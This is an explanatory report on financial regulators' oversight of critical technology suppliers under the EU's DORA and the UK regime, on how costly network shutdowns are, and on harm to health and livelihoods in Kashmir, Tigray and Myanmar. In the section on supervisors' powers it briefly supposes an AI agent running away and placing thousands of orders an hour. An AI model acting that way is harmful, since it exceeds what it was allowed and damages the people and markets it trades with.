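The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record which technology firms they depend on and show that record to regulators. Few other businesses have to do this. DORA also lets financial authorities directly supervise critical third parties, the technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The UK began supervising critical third parties in July 2026. Lawmakers designed these rules for outages and cyberattacks rather than deliberate halts, but a bank that loses its cloud service for a day suffers much the same harm whatever the cause.

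### Supplier registers and exit plans

The EU's DORA requires a financial firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. The firm must mark which contracts support a critical or important function, roughly one whose loss would seriously damage the firm or interrupt its services. It reports new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year, and the supervisor can ask for the whole register.

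Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it would have several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. If the supplier may pass work to subcontractors, the firm must assess whether a long chain of them would make the work hard to monitor.

Each important function also needs an exit plan. If a bank runs its payments software on a rented cloud, the plan must identify somewhere else to run it, such as a second cloud or the bank's own data center, and explain how to move the software and data there. The bank must test the plan and review it periodically. Its contract must require the cloud company to keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves out. DORA requires this period to be "adequate" but sets no minimum length.

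### How the EU chose 19 critical suppliers

Three European authorities decide together which suppliers are critical. One covers banking, one insurance and pensions, and one securities markets. They have to consider four things:

1. How badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use it and the size of their assets.
2. How important those firms are to the financial system, and how far other firms depend on them.
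3. How much financial firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, either directly or through subcontractors.
4. How hard the supplier would be to replace, because it has few competitors or because moving to one would be slow, costly or risky.

The authorities collected the firms' registers, assessed the suppliers and gave those they judged critical a chance to reply, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the telecoms companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom, the data center operator Equinix, and the financial data provider Bloomberg.

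No card network is on the list. DORA exempts financial firms that provide technology to other financial firms, and suppliers that central banks already oversee under certain other arrangements. Someone preparing to halt a payment rail would therefore probably have to ask that rail's overseer about the likely damage.

### Inspections, recommendations and fines

Each critical supplier has a lead overseer. The European Banking Authority has that role for all 19, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The overseer can demand documents, question staff, enter offices and seal records. It can then recommend changes, such as faster security updates or contract terms that make a single point of failure less likely.

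A supplier that withholds documents or obstructs an inspection faces a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company that takes in €1 billion a day could owe €10 million a day, or about €1.8 billion over six months, half a percent of its yearly turnover. These fines don't apply to a supplier that rejects the overseer's recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicly name the company if the explanation is poor.

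Many of the suppliers are American. DORA lets financial firms use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. But the overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports doubts among risk managers about how much control this gives the EU over US cloud companies.

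### Making financial firms stop using a supplier

DORA's strongest measure applies to a critical supplier's customers. As a last resort, a financial firm's supervisor can order the firm to suspend its use of all or part of the supplier's service until the risks the overseer identified have been addressed. The supervisor can also require the firm to end the contract. The supervisor is the European Central Bank for the euro area's largest banks and a national authority for most other firms.

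The procedure has several steps before the service stops.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how planned recommendations would affect customers outside finance | Supplier | 30 days |
| Accept the recommendations or explain why not | Supplier | 60 days |
| Warn a financial firm that it has not dealt with the risk | The firm's supervisor | A decision may follow within 60 days |
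| Carry out the exit plan | Financial firm | As long as the supervisor considers necessary |

If the supplier uses all its time, the first two steps alone take three months. Before ordering a suspension, the supervisor has to consider how serious the problem is, how long it has lasted, and whether stopping would endanger the firm's own business despite its efforts to avoid disruption.

This would be a targeted halt, since a hospital or a shop using the same cloud could carry on. The lead overseer must also limit the risk of disruption to customers outside finance when it uses its own powers. Few emergency powers so directly require consideration of bystanders. But a suspension could leave a gap, because an agent run by someone outside finance would keep its access to the service.

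National supervisors might also disagree, so that banks in one country stop using a supplier while banks in a neighbouring country continue. The lead overseer can try to get the supervisors to agree, but only by issuing non-binding, unpublished opinions.

### The UK and the United States

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the advice of financial regulators. It considers whether a disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Bank of England then oversees the suppliers together with the FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

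The UK Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties, for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Broadridge, Bottomline and Form3 on November 17. UK regulators supervise only the services at each company that the financial system relies on. The Treasury expects the list to stay short.

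The regulators can require these suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruptions and to report incidents in stages to the authorities and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, by the law firm Linklaters, adds that suppliers must assess their own compliance each year and meet the regulators to discuss the main risks. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created the regime, also lets the regulators order a critical supplier to take or stop an action. They can ultimately bar a supplier that breaks the rules from serving financial firms. These powers are more direct than those of the EU overseer, who can only recommend changes.

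The United States has no comparable list. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal bank regulators can examine the work a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. The Act has no procedure for declaring a supplier critical to the financial system as a whole.

### AI model providers are not yet on the lists

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January, a UK parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of these, the Treasury has designated only the cloud providers.

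The EU may move first. At a conference in Paris on December 2, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier apply to be designated, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

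Supervision of cloud providers may already cover some model services. Google develops its own models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's. But the lists name companies, not services, so they don't show whether model services are covered. Supervising the cloud may also help little if the model provider withdraws a model. In June 2026, Amazon cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request while Amazon's cloud was working normally. A bank that had built a service on either model would have lost access to the model, however resilient Amazon's data centers were.

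In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the financial sector's reliance on a small number of cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found that authorities were only beginning to monitor how financial firms use AI. It also found that heavy reliance on a few suppliers could leave those firms vulnerable when there are few alternatives.

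A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, those that matter most to the firms, contain AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A halt at a model provider could therefore affect important parts of finance. The figure doesn't show how much of finance a single halt would affect, since the 53% could be spread across dozens of suppliers or concentrated in three.

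### Would the registers reveal the damage in advance?

If an official were considering a halt at a cloud company, supervisors could use the registers to anticipate some of the effects by finding the banks with contracts there and the important functions those contracts support. They could do this in advance for the whole sector, which neither the cloud company nor any single bank could easily do. The European authorities have already used the registers in a similar way to choose the 19 suppliers.

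AI models will be harder to trace. Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software from one company and a customer-service agent from another, and both products use the same AI model. The bank may appear to have spread its risk across two suppliers. DORA requires it to examine chains of subcontractors, and if it has done that properly, it should find the shared model provider. But if either software company switches to a different model and the bank doesn't find out until a review months later, the supervisor will have outdated information until then.

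The registers also cover only the financial system. They can show that a bank's payments depend on a certain cloud, but not that a pharmacy will have no stock if the bank can't process its payment to a wholesaler. Because they record contracts, they would be unlikely to reveal a technical fault like the one that spread the 2025 Amazon outage to customers outside Virginia.

From 2027, financial firms will have to give UK regulators more detailed information about their suppliers. Firms will still have to do their own checks, and Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises them to keep tracing their dependencies and testing how they would respond to a disruption.

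### Could a supervisor order, soften or prevent a halt?

A European supervisor can't use DORA's suspension power against a model provider today, because the power covers only designated suppliers. Even after a designation, the power would be too slow to stop runaway activity. An agent that places thousands of orders an hour could do most of its damage before the supplier had finished commenting on the draft recommendations. The UK power to give a supplier direct instructions looks better suited to an emergency, but it also covers only designated suppliers, and no specialist AI developer has been designated.

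Supervisors are better placed to soften a halt that somebody else orders. They could tell that person which banks would lose which services, warn the banks, and ask for a few hours' delay so that payments in progress can finish. But the person ordering the halt may not contact them. UK and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026), but the halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with the US Commerce Department, which is not one of those authorities.

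DORA's oversight powers would not let a European supervisor veto an order like that. The contract wouldn't help much either, because a supplier that has promised its customers a transition period will probably still stop if its own government orders it to do so that afternoon and threatens prosecution. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its own account, to take down both models. A bank could have switched to a second model in that time only if it had already connected and tested one.

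### When the suspension is itself the disruption

As a last resort, the authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of a designated supplier. But they designate suppliers because finance would struggle without them, so ordering several large banks to leave the same cloud could cause the kind of failure the law is meant to avoid.

DORA makes the suspension slow and predictable. The supervisor must weigh the danger to each firm's business and give it time to carry out its exit plan. It may also suspend only part of a service, so a bank might have to stop letting an AI model approve payments but keep using it to draft letters. The supplier has to cooperate with the banks while they leave. These rules offer real protection when the problem is slow, such as when a cloud company refuses for a year to fix weak security.

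Exit plans are less convincing when many firms have to leave a provider at once. If 40 banks all name the same second cloud, each bank can test its plan successfully, but the cloud may not have room for all 40 together. Google's London region had a small version of this problem in October 2026. The European authorities review the risks from shared suppliers every year and could check then whether many plans rely on the same second cloud. They would have to compare the plans and ask that cloud's provider how much spare capacity it has.

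## Estimating the economic cost of a shutdown

Supplier registers and dependency maps can show who would lose a service in a halt, but not how much money they would lose. Most estimates of the cost of stopping a service for everyone concern network shutdowns, in which a government deliberately cuts or severely slows internet or phone service. These estimates vary enormously. For a day of shutdown in Bangladesh in 2024, one widely used calculator gives about $43 million and another gives $410,943.

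### What the $19.7 billion for 2025 covers

The best-known annual total comes from Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, services that people use to get around internet blocks. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion. Top10VPN campaigns against internet censorship and also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it advises readers of the report to install a VPN.

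Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the world total. Almost a fifth of that total, $3.73 billion, comes from a single Russian measure that let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load. People could reach the sites but not use them. Top10VPN treated the sites as blocked and calls the resulting cost a high-level approximation.

The number of shutdowns is a poor guide to their total cost. By the same method, 114 shutdowns in 2022 cost an estimated $24.6 billion, nearly all of it in Russia. In 2025, governments cut the internet during school exams almost as often as they did to control information, but the exam shutdowns usually lasted a few hours and cost little more than $140 million in total.

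The digital rights group Access Now and its KeepItOn coalition counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to Vodafone. The coalition includes any deliberate disruption that makes communications effectively unusable for a specific population or place, a definition quoted in the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). Top10VPN's rules are narrower:

- It leaves out cuts too small to matter economically. Jordan blocked messaging apps around exam centers for up to 90 minutes at a time, which fell below the threshold.
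- It merges similar outages that happen at the same time. One Russian group estimated more than 600 local incidents over the summer, but Top10VPN lists 57 shutdowns in Russia for the whole year.
- It drops a social media block after 365 days, on the assumption that users have moved to other platforms.

Vodafone, a network operator pressing governments for stricter limits on shutdowns, cites the 313 shutdowns alongside a cost of nearly $20 billion. That estimate covers only the shutdowns on Top10VPN's shorter list.

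### How the calculators work

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published an influential method in 2016. It takes the part of a country's GDP that comes from the digital economy, then adjusts for the length of the shutdown, the share of people it reaches and knock-on losses. West estimated that shutdowns in 19 countries had cost at least $2.4 billion. According to Advocacy Assembly's guide *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a 2016 report by the consultancy Deloitte found that the cost depends on how a government disrupts the network, how long the disruption lasts and how connected the country already is.

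CIPESA, an African technology policy group, later developed a version for sub-Saharan Africa. It adds estimates of lost investor confidence and of the higher return investors might demand from a country that cuts its internet.

The monitoring group NetBlocks built both methods into an online calculator, the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), which Top10VPN uses. NetBlocks describes the results as rough estimates. The latest update it lists, from November 2021, added data for 2020. To allow for growth, NetBlocks raises the African figures by 20% for each year since CIPESA published them, a rate that doubles them in under four years. It launched COST with the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, as an advocacy tool, and one of its managers hoped the results would make governments "think twice".

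The Internet Society also has a calculator, NetLoss, which compares the economies of countries with more and fewer shutdowns. Governments often cut the internet during unrest, and unrest harms the economy by itself. To separate the two effects, NetLoss first uses conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how many days of shutdown a country will have. It then estimates how yearly GDP changes with the predicted days, after allowing for inflation, education, urbanization and the age of the population.

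| Method | Main inputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | GDP, size of the digital economy, people affected, length | Digital business stops during the cut and nobody catches up later |
| CIPESA | The internet sector's share of GDP, length, investor confidence and risk | Analysts can put a price on lost confidence |
| COST | Brookings and CIPESA formulas with 2020 data | The digital economy has kept growing at an assumed rate |
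| NetLoss | Yearly GDP, conflicts, elections, earlier shutdowns | Elections and earlier shutdowns affect GDP only by making new shutdowns likelier |

The NetLoss assumption is doubtful, because a government that keeps cutting the internet may scare off investors in other ways too.

Internet Society (2025) gives an example of the final calculation, for a ten-day blackout in India in 2021:

0.0000085 × 100 × $27.9 billion of GDP a day × 10 days × 0.35 = $83.1 million

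The first number is the estimated effect of a day's shutdown, and 0.35 is the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional blackouts rather than blocks on particular services. The result is 0.03% of what India produced in ten days. Multiplying by that share is strange, because a share of 0.70 would have doubled the estimated cost of the same blackout.

*Net Loss*, by three Internet Society researchers (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), compares their calculator with COST for a one-day shutdown in India. COST gave a loss of $1.43 billion, 21 times their figure of $67.9 million. They suggest that COST may be too high, but their own results are hard to reconcile. A table in the same paper puts the loss for a day in India at about $8 billion, which is more than COST's estimate. The paper's average loss of $86.58 per person for each extra day of shutdown is more than four times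 what the average person produced in a day in the countries that had shutdowns. The researchers also caution that they found correlations and can't show that shutdowns caused the losses.

### One day in Bangladesh

On August 4, 2024, Bangladesh cut mobile internet for about 24 hours. The next morning, the whole country lost its connection for about three hours, according to Internet Society (2024). NetLoss estimates that the one-day shutdown cost $410,943, or less than a quarter of a cent for each of the country's roughly 176 million people. The Internet Society calls this estimate conservative.

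Top10VPN used COST to estimate that Bangladesh lost $796.6 million in 444 hours of shutdowns during 2024. This averages $43 million a day, about 105 times the NetLoss figure. The comparison is rough because the average combines all that year's shutdowns, which may have differed in severity.

Most of the gap comes from how the calculators work. COST treats the day's digital business as lost. NetLoss estimates the loss from yearly GDP, where it is very hard to detect. A day is 0.27% of a year, so even if a shutdown destroyed 4% of one day's output, yearly GDP would fall by only about 0.01%, and it varies by far more than that for other reasons. Yearly figures do have the advantage of including purchases that people postponed and made later in the year.

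In July 2024, Internet Society (2024) also used NetLoss to estimate the loss from a shutdown in Bangladesh at more than $3.5 million a day, over eight times the August figure. Bangladesh's economy can't have shrunk that much in a few weeks. The Internet Society has since updated the NetLoss method, which may explain the lower figure in its later brief.

Bangladeshi businesses reported much larger losses. A software trade group said its members lost 5 billion taka in the five-day July blackout, according to The Daily Star (2024). That is about $8.5 million a day, more than twice the NetLoss estimate at the time for the entire economy. An e-commerce group reported losses of 17 billion taka over 13 days. Both groups had reason to emphasize the damage, and the e-commerce group attributed its reported losses partly to a nationwide curfew.

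The largest figure, $10 billion, also includes losses from the curfew. A chamber of foreign investors said Bangladesh had lost that much from the internet shutdown and the curfew together, according to The Financial Express' *FICCI sends SOS to lift curfew as economy endures $10b hit*. *GNI Calls for Safeguarding Human Rights Online in Bangladesh*, a statement by the online rights group Global Network Initiative, later gave the same amount as the cost of the shutdown alone.

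The NetLoss figure for August is too low to believe. COST's $43 million is more plausible if it is read as the value of the digital business a shutdown interrupts in a day rather than the country's permanent loss.

### Iran's blackout in 2026

Iran cut off the internet for about 20 days in January 2026 and again from February 28, when war began. In *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, the fact-checking site Factnameh (2026) estimated the direct loss using a simple version of the Brookings approach. It multiplied Iran's GDP of about $1,016 million a day by the digital economy's 4% share, which gives about $40 million a day, or more than $2.5 billion over the 66 days of shutdown up to mid-April.

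Other estimates are close to this. Simon Migliano, Top10VPN's head of research, put the January loss at $37.4 million a day, according to Context (2026). Iran's communications minister gave a figure worth about $38 million at the official exchange rate, of which only a tenth was damage to the core of the digital economy. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses of $30 million to $40 million, or $70 million to $80 million including indirect losses. The head of a computer engineers' organization put direct losses in January lower, at $20.6 million a day, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*.

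The minister broadly agreed with the shutdown's critics about its cost, even though his own government ordered it. But they may have agreed partly because they used similar methods. Factnameh and COST both start from the size of the digital economy, and the minister didn't explain his calculation. The size of the digital economy is also uncertain. Iran International puts it at 5% to 6% of GDP, which would raise Factnameh's result to between $51 million and $61 million a day.

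Factnameh's method overstates the cost by counting the entire digital economy as lost, although Iranians could still use many domestic platforms. It also understates the cost by leaving out losses in other industries, which Factnameh thinks could be about as large as the direct losses. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

### Phone, payment and software records

Using records of what people did during a shutdown avoids some of these assumptions. In 2021, authorities in the Indian state of Rajasthan cut off the internet in some areas for a day to prevent cheating in an exam. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023) used anonymized phone locations to compare activity around shops and other businesses on either side of the shutdown's boundary. Phones can find their position by satellite and store it while offline. Activity was 25% to 35% lower on the side without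 internet.

This is strong evidence that a short internet shutdown disrupts ordinary commerce, not only online business. But the phone data record where people went, not what they spent, so they don't establish that sales fell by a third. Some shoppers may have crossed to the connected side, which would widen the difference between the two sides, and others may have shopped the next day instead.

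Payment records would come closer to measuring the money lost. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* cites one source's claim that online payments in Iran halved in the first two weeks of the 2022 protests. But the protests themselves would have kept some people from shopping. Tagat and colleagues note that over a third of the companies in a World Bank survey in Myanmar said limited internet access had severely constrained their business. A survey like this can't be used to calculate a daily loss, though.

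There is also an early AI case, from April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, from a base of 2.4%. After that, the researchers found no significant difference.

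Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a 50% fall in output, but their three other measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did developers who listed no organization. Italians also turned to tools for bypassing the block, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the time spent on this caused the dip. A payment agent blocked by its card network may have no similar workaround.

### Lost sales and postponed sales

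A café owner who can't buy a water filter during a shutdown may buy it the next day, but if the owner can't order a taxi and walks home, the driver loses that fare for good. A purchase may also move to another shop, which harms the first shop but not the overall economy. Trade groups that add up missing sales during a shutdown will overstate the lasting loss unless they subtract what customers buy afterward.

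If businesses make up for lost work, their activity should rise above normal once service returns. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no such rebound in Italian software releases over the next three business days. But releases are so rare that a small rebound would be hard to detect.

Most shutdowns are short enough that people can make many of their delayed purchases afterward. The Internet Society recorded 916 shutdowns from 2019 to 2025, and 70.8% of them lasted a day or less, according to Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*. COST doesn't account for these delayed purchases. When Uganda cut the internet for 101 hours in January 2026, Top10VPN estimated a loss of $3.8 million a day and $16 million in total, which assumes the same hourly loss on the fifth day as on the first.

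Long shutdowns can cost more per day because small firms run out of cash. Factnameh expects some Iranian businesses to close permanently even after access returns. But people also adapt. Top10VPN accounts for this in social media blocks with an abrupt cutoff, counting the full cost for 365 days and nothing after that. Dawn reports that Top10VPN's 2024 figures put the cost of Pakistan's block on the social network X, which began in February, at $1.34 billion. This is probably too high, since users had months to move to other platforms or install a VPN.

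Dawn reports that an 864-hour internet shutdown in the Pakistani province of Balochistan cost only $11.8 million. Top10VPN scales a regional loss to the region's share of national GDP, so its estimates for poor regions are low however much hardship a shutdown causes. The figures may also omit informal work that people arrange by phone.

### A one-day halt to agents' payments

Similar arithmetic can give a first estimate for AI agents, though applying the method to them is an inference. Suppose agents normally make 2 million payments a day on a card network, averaging $40 each, and the network refuses all of them for one day. These numbers are invented. Two million payments a day is about one for every 400 transactions Visa processes.

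1. The halt stops 2 million × $40 = $80 million in payments.
2. Sellers' value added is 30% of this, or $24 million. Value added is the price minus what the seller paid other firms for goods and services. If a shop bought a $40 filter for $28, it adds $12. When the sale fails, the shop still has the filter.
3. Customers make 70% of the purchases later, or pay for them without an agent. The remaining 30% of $24 million is a direct loss of $7.2 million.

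The share that customers recover matters most and is the hardest to know. The loss is $2.4 million if they recover 90% and $24 million if they recover nothing. That share would also change during a longer halt. People might get used to buying filters themselves, while purchases that agents make from other agents might stop. Multiplying the daily loss of $7.2 million by seven may therefore give a badly wrong estimate for a week.

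The estimate counts only the sellers' losses. If a customer never buys the filter, the shop will eventually order one fewer, and the manufacturer will lose a sale too. Buyers can lose far more than the price of the item. Suppose one payment in a thousand was for something urgent, such as a part for a broken freezer, and each delay spoiled $3,000 worth of food. Those 2,000 delays would cause $6 million in damage, nearly as much as the direct loss.

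Missed deadlines can also be costly. If a halted agent can't pay a $40 renewal fee on the last day, its owner may lose a web address or insurance. If the owner pays the next day, the fee would appear in the calculation only as a small postponed payment, even if the website has gone offline or the insurer refuses a claim.

Lost trust could outlast a shutdown. People in Bangladesh's technology industry told The Daily Star that the biggest blow from the 2024 shutdown was to the industry's image abroad. A firm whose halted agent failed to pay its suppliers might go back to paying invoices by hand, and the suppliers might ask for cash in advance. Counting only the payments that failed during the halt would miss both costs.

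## Assessing harm to health, emergency services and livelihoods

Estimates of lost business leave out patients who can't reach a doctor and families who can't get at their savings. The long network shutdowns in Kashmir (from August 2019), the Ethiopian region of Tigray (from November 2020) and Myanmar (from February 2021) give some idea of this harm. But each came with a curfew, a siege or a war, which would have hurt people even if their phones had kept working.

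### Hospital visits in Kashmir

On August 5, 2019, India ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, restricted movement there, and cut off landlines, mobile phones and the internet. Landlines started coming back first, in September. According to Outlook India's *Blocked Artery Declogged*, slow 2G mobile internet returned in January 2020, and fast mobile internet returned only 18 months after the shutdown began.

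*A comparative study to determine the impact of double lockdown* (Tali, Majeed and colleagues, 2023) used the records of one children's department in the Kashmiri town of Anantnag.

| Period | Outpatient visits | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 to August 4, 2019 | 8,817 | 666 |
| August 5 to September 4, 2019 (first month of the shutdown) | 4,880 | 504 |
| January 5 to February 4, 2020 | 18,812 | 552 |
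| February 25 to March 24, 2020 | 26,033 | 909 |
| March 25 to April 24, 2020 (pandemic lockdown) | 7,056 | 437 |

In the first month, outpatient visits fell by 45% and admissions by 24%. Tali and colleagues mainly blame the limits on movement and the lack of transport, and later figures support this explanation. By January, visits were more than double the July figure, although mobile internet was only beginning to return. The pandemic lockdown then reduced visits by 73% without a new region-wide blackout, though fear of infection also kept people away. But phone calls had also resumed by January, so the effects of losing phones and of the curfew can't be separated using these records.

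The department's records also can't show how many children died because of the shutdown. The department recorded one death in the month before it and one in the month after, but it sent most critically ill children to another hospital and had no count of deaths at home. Its breakdown by illness is unreliable too, because it adds up to 658 admissions in a month when the total was 504.

A chest hospital in Srinagar, Kashmir's largest city, had about 2,500 outpatients in four weeks when it would normally expect 9,000, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *CD Hospital witnesses significant drop in patient inflow since Aug 5*. Medical Dialogues (2019) reported a government figure of nearly 700,000 outpatient visits to Kashmir's hospitals in August. Hospitals were still treating many people, but without a normal August for comparison, that total can't show how many stayed away.

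Restrictions on movement can cause falls this large without a blackout. During India's national pandemic lockdown in 2020, medical services under government insurance fell by 51% even though critical care was officially exempt, according to *The effects of India's COVID-19 lockdown on critical non-COVID health care*. Firstpost's *Communications blockade, lack of public transport in Kashmir cut off patients* reported that many people accompanying patients in Srinagar thought the lack of public transport was worse than the communications blackout.

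### What doctors lost with their phones

Doctors' accounts are better evidence of what the blackout did by itself, because they describe tasks that need a connection. In The Wire's *Kashmir needs more healthcare now but without the internet it's getting less*, a junior doctor in Srinagar had a feverish patient whose symptoms he didn't recognize. He couldn't look up the symptoms or call a senior colleague, so he treated the patient on his best guess. Another doctor described surgery running late while a staff member walked between departments looking for senior physicians. Some hospitals ran out of medicines and test kits and couldn't order more. More than 3,000 applications for help from a government health insurance program were also held up.

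Families had used social media to find blood donors. After the cutoff, one family in Srinagar had to wait until the next day for a relative to give blood, according to Firstpost.

The clearest loss was Save Heart Kashmir, a WhatsApp group in which heart specialists advised doctors at small hospitals. It included about 130 hospitals and 1,200 doctors, according to *Providing Optimal Regional Care for Time sensitive Cardiac Emergencies by using Smartphones*. Doctors sent in heart tracings and usually got an answer within one or two minutes. In its first 500 days, the group helped treat 770 severe heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs, or about 46 a month.

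NDTV's *Restore Internet And Save Lives, Say Kashmir Doctors Who Use WhatsApp* (2019) reported that doctors in the group thought its loss might have led to several deaths. This is plausible because these drugs work best early, but it is not a count of deaths. Firstpost's *Due to internet ban, Save Heart Kashmir WhatsApp initiative remains defunct* quoted Nasir Shamas, one of the group's founders, as saying that doctors had still managed some of the worst emergencies because of their earlier training. The 46 cases a month therefore roughly indicate how many patients faced a greater risk, and most of them may still have received the right treatment.

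### Work and schooling in Kashmir

*Kashmir's Internet Siege* (2020), a report by JKCCS, a coalition of human rights groups, describes the losses of Shahnawaz Khan, an apple grower. He normally sent photographs of his fruit to agents in Delhi and bargained over the price. With his phone cut off, an agent sold his first load for 500 rupees per 10 kilograms. When his landline came back in mid-September, he called the agent and got the price raised to 750 rupees, though he thought the apples were worth at least 1,000. Because one phone call recovered half the difference between 500 and 1,000 rupees, the blackout probably caused much of his loss.

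The local chamber of commerce estimated that more than 500,000 people in Kashmir lost their jobs in about five months, but not all of those losses can be attributed to the internet shutdown. The government had told tourists to leave, and shops were shut, so many hotels and guides would have lost their income even with the internet working.

Schools and colleges in Kashmir closed in August 2019, months before the pandemic lockdown, according to Modern Ghana's *Kashmir rights group complains of India's policy*. With the internet also cut, students could not switch to online lessons. During the pandemic, a private schools association joined journalists in asking India's Supreme Court to restore fast mobile internet, partly so that children could study. These sources include no test scores or other measure of how much learning was lost because of the internet cut.

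### Tigray under war and siege

War began in Tigray on November 4, 2020, and for two months the whole region had no phones, electricity, banks or transport. Some services then returned. By March 2021, calls and texts worked in and around the regional capital, Mekelle, but the internet was still off, according to a reporter's account published by CPJ, a press freedom group. After Tigrayan forces retook Mekelle in late June, the federal government cut everything off again and blocked food and fuel. OpenGlobalRights' *Weaponizing internet shutdowns to evade accountability for rights violations* calls the shutdown, which lasted more than two years, the longest ever recorded.

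*War related disruption of clinical tuberculosis services in Tigray, Ethiopia* (Gebrehiwot, Gebregergis and colleagues, 2024) covers a random sample of 69 of 229 health facilities. The war had destroyed the tuberculosis registers of 19. The other 50 treated 259 tuberculosis patients a month before the war and 169 in its first month.

The change varied widely within Tigray. In the northwest, the monthly number fell from 24 to an average of 5.4 during the war, while in the south it barely changed, from 77 to 75. The whole region lost phone service at first, so the blackout can't explain most of this difference. Fighting, looting and displacement are better explanations. The facilities lost 103 of their 138 microscopes to theft or damage, and patient numbers in Mekelle more than doubled as people went there for care.

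Hunger also rose sharply. *Armed conflict and household food insecurity* (Weldegiargis, Abebe and colleagues, 2023) reports moderate or severe hunger in 35.9% of 4,375 households with a baby surveyed in July and August 2021, compared with 3.3% in a 2019 survey. The full siege was then only weeks old, so the war before it had probably caused most of this hunger. The regional agriculture bureau estimated that 75% of livestock had been looted or slaughtered.

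The loss of banking is easier to trace. Legesse, Hadush and colleagues (2024), in *Lived experience of healthcare providers amidst war and siege*, interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and midwives at Mekelle's Ayder hospital in February and March 2022. None had been paid for nine months, and they couldn't draw on their savings because the banks were blocked. Staff skipped meals, and some collapsed at work. One nurse had left her children at home asking for bread she couldn't afford. An intern said about 60 of the hospital's 180 interns had left.

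Of the evidence in the three cases, these interviews come closest to showing the effects of a long halt at a payment rail. They show that people with savings can go hungry when they can't withdraw them. But the siege also made food scarce and expensive. Legesse and colleagues chose their 20 participants for varied experience, so the interviews can't show how common each hardship was. Patients died for lack of intravenous fluids and oxygen, and working phones could not have brought these through the blockade. The blackout did cut people off from their families. One doctor hadn't heard from her husband, who lived elsewhere in Ethiopia.

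Aid suffered from the same combination of causes. *Perilous medicine in Tigray*, a review of roughly 40 documents, found 15 that described a siege or interrupted services. Of those 15, seven mentioned telecommunications, six banking and six fuel. An aid agency needs telecommunications to find out who is hungry, banks to pay its staff and fuel to deliver food, so restoring telecommunications alone would have helped only a little.

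### Myanmar and the limits of testimony

Internet and phone service failed in several regions of Myanmar on February 1, 2021, the day the military seized power, according to Scoop's *Access Now Condemns Myanmar's Internet Shutdown During Military Coup*. Repeated shutdowns have since accompanied the fighting. The United Nations counted more than 1.4 million displaced people at the end of 2022, of whom 1.1 million had fled because of the coup, according to Global Voices' *How internet shutdowns in Myanmar have been endangering lives* (2023). They fled violence rather than the shutdown, but the blackout made it harder for aid workers to follow the crisis and deliver help.

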